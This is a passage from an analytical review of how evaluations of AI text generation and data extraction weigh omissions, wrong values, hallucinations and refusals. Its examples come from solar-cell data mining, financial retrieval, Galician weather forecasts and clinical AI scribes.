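They expect the full pipeline to perform better because the filters remove errors. Removing errors should raise precision, but deleting values can't raise recall, and half of the voltages are already missing.

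The choice to put precision first is reasonable for a database that researchers use to study trends across thousands of cells. If values go missing at random, the median voltage hardly changes. But some deletions are not random. The program excludes any efficiency of 27.5% or more to keep out cells with several light-absorbing layers, so it would also exclude a genuine record efficiency in that range for a single-layer cell.

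A much larger gap arises before any of these checks, because only 75 of the 311 relevant papers the program identified over 106 days were open access and went on to extraction.

### How to count a refusal

READ can also leave a value out by declining to answer. Its accuracy score treats a refusal as correct for the five questions that the accounts can't answer and as wrong for the other 46. Tamang and colleagues also count the refusals separately, so the number of wrong answers can be worked out:

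| Way of searching the accounts | Correct | Refused an answerable question | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 30 | 1 | 20 |
| Keyword search | 26 | 7 | 18 |
| Keywords and embeddings | 15 | 12 | 24 |
| Repeated embedding search | 14 | 8 | 29 |
| Single embedding search | 8 | 11 | 32 |

Single embedding search improved to 18 correct answers when it could retrieve twice as many passages.

READ gives four more correct answers than keyword search and two more wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than twice the credit for a correct one. With 1 point for a correct answer and a 3-point penalty for a wrong one, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 75%, keyword search is ahead by 2 points. With only 51 questions, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

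Tamang and colleagues consider a refusal the best way for retrieval to fail and a plausible wrong figure worse, but both score zero on their accuracy measure. Their groundedness measure is too generous to refusals, because a refusal that contains no figures passes automatically. The published 47.9% for single embedding search can only be 23 out of 48 responses, but that system gave only 39 answers, so the count must include refusals. The system combining keywords and embeddings refused most often and also has the highest groundedness, at 72%.

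### Asking experts about severity

González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, asked a meteorologist how much their model's errors and omissions mattered, which a count alone doesn't show. The model wrote forecasts in Spanish from tables that give one of 20 sky conditions, such as "showers" or "high clouds", for each of 32 zones of Galicia in the morning, afternoon and night. The values are categories, so the check has no numeric tolerance.

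A program records an omission if the text doesn't mention a condition in the table. It records a hallucination if the text mentions a condition that isn't in the table or puts one in the wrong part of Galicia. Across 272 forecasts, it found omissions in 160 texts and 46 hallucinations in total.

The meteorologist graded each hallucination as admissible, partially admissible or inadmissible, and judged 12 of the 46 admissible. One forecast mentioned hail when the table listed only showers and sunny intervals, but occasional hail is likely in such weather. Only a random sample of the omissions was reviewed, and only informally. Many were harmless, and in some cases the meteorologist preferred them to a long list of every condition. The program can't distinguish harmless omissions from serious ones, so it counts a missing storm the same as missing high clouds.

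In medicine, the consequences can be more serious. *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting errors in patient records, gives the example of a blood glucose of 96 mg/dL that becomes 196, which could lead to unnecessary emergency treatment. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven commercial products that summarise consultations, using eight conversations between actors. Four doctors rated the severity of every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal):

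| Type of error | Share of all errors | Rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Inaccuracy, such as 1 week for 1 year | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Hallucination | 7.8% | 18.8% |

Omissions were typically less serious than false statements, but they were so common that they made up 60% of the errors rated 4 or higher. Draper and colleagues don't count numeric errors separately.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, compared ward records by models and doctors for 256 poisoning patients. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions per record, DeepSeek-V3.2 1.62, and doctors 0.68. The models also made somewhat more inaccuracies than the doctors, but about as many fabrications. Among the numeric mistakes, DeepSeek put a severity score one point too high in several cases, and doctors confused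 milligrams with grams.

Reviewers found potential for permanent harm or worse in 8 records from DeepSeek, 5 from GPT-5.1 and 2 from doctors. Zhu and colleagues call this difference significant (p = 0.02), but a standard chi-squared test on these counts gives p = 0.16.

Wrong entries can outnumber omissions in clinical tasks. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports 36 wrong entries and 10 omissions among 2,160 items in simulated medication histories. One wrong entry gave a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg, a relative error of 10%. Omissions are probably easier to notice in a medication history because it has known fields to fill in, such as the drug's name and strength.

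### Where the weights come from

| Field | Tolerance | Treatment of omissions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic reports | 1 percentage point for changes, as an example | Lower the F1, and probably the consistency score | None for the weights |
| Financial questions | 0.5% | Refusing an answerable question counts as wrong | The tolerance allows for rounding but separates different figures |
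| Solar cell database | 0.2 percentage points between stated and calculated efficiency | The program creates them by deleting doubtful values | Accuracy matters more than completeness |
| Weather forecasts | None, since the values are categories | Counted, but not formally graded | Many are harmless, and listing everything makes texts long |
| Medical summaries | None, people judge each error | Counted and rated from 1 to 5 | A few serious errors may matter more than many minor ones |

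None of these projects derived its weights from the measured consequences of errors. Draper and colleagues come closest, because doctors rated each error's likely effect, but nobody observed what happened to a patient. One version of their score then converts an average rating w into e^w − e points, a formula the researchers assumed. An error rated 5 counts for 146 points, 31 times as much as the 4.67 points for an error rated 2.

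The ratings allow a rough estimate of how much worse an inaccuracy is than an omission. An inaccuracy was 3.3 times as likely as an omission to be rated 4 or higher. If it is also 3.3 times as harmful, a model should state a value only when it is at least 70% likely to be right, since 1 − 1/3.3 is about 0.70. Under an F-score with CaTS-Bench's weight of 0.3 on accuracy, that threshold would never exceed 30%. The estimate comes from eight acted consultations and covers mistakes of every kind, so the ratio for numbers alone could be quite different.
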